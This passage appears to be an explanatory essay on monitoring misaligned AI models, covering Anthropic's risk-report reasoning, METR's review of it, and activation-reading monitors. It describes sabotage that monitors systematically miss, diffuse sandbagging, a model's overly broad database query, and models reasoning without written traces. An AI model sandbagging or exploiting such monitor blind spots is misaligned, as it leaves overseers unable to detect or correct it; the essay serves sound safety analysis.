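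For reversible harm, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably try more than once, that monitoring would cover many of the attempts, and that at least one would probably be noticed and stopped. If each attempt has a 60% chance of detection, ten independent attempts would all escape about once in 10,000 times. But if a monitor misses the first attempt because it can't detect that type of sabotage, it will probably miss the other nine. Anthropic argues separately about irreversible harm, where catching a later attempt might be too late, and about diffuse sandbagging, in which a model quietly underperforms across many tasks.

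METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Unless we know how likely the methods are to detect serious misalignment (their sensitivity), we can't tell how much it means that they haven't detected any.

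Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not test the monitoring themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during publication. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their agreement also relied on the model's limited capabilities, so it may not last, because more of the argument would depend on detection if the model were more capable.

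Neither the report's main claims nor METR's criticisms are specifically about SAE latents, so it would be wrong to cite either as an assessment of them. Anthropic came closer to relying on silent latents when it concluded that Mythos Preview's overly broad database query was accidental, but that conclusion was about a single action, not the model's overall safety.

The pressure to use internal readings is growing, however. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes work that could help with safety within about 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A clean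 transcript is therefore becoming weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, which makes monitors that read activations more valuable.

Lindsey considers tools that translate activations into text, such as the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the most promising for this. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That assessment covers only these monitors, not SAE latents. Text descriptions avoid the cutoffs that make latents switch on or off, but they can still leave out something important. In the hidden-objective game, for example, some left out reward models.

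A monitor can be useful as a second line of defence even if its silence is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose the other safeguards miss 20% of serious misconduct. An internal monitor that catches half of those misses would reduce the figure to 10%, but one that catches only what the other safeguards catch would leave it at 20%, even if its overall sensitivity were high. To find out what the monitor adds, developers should therefore test it on misconduct that the other safeguards missed.
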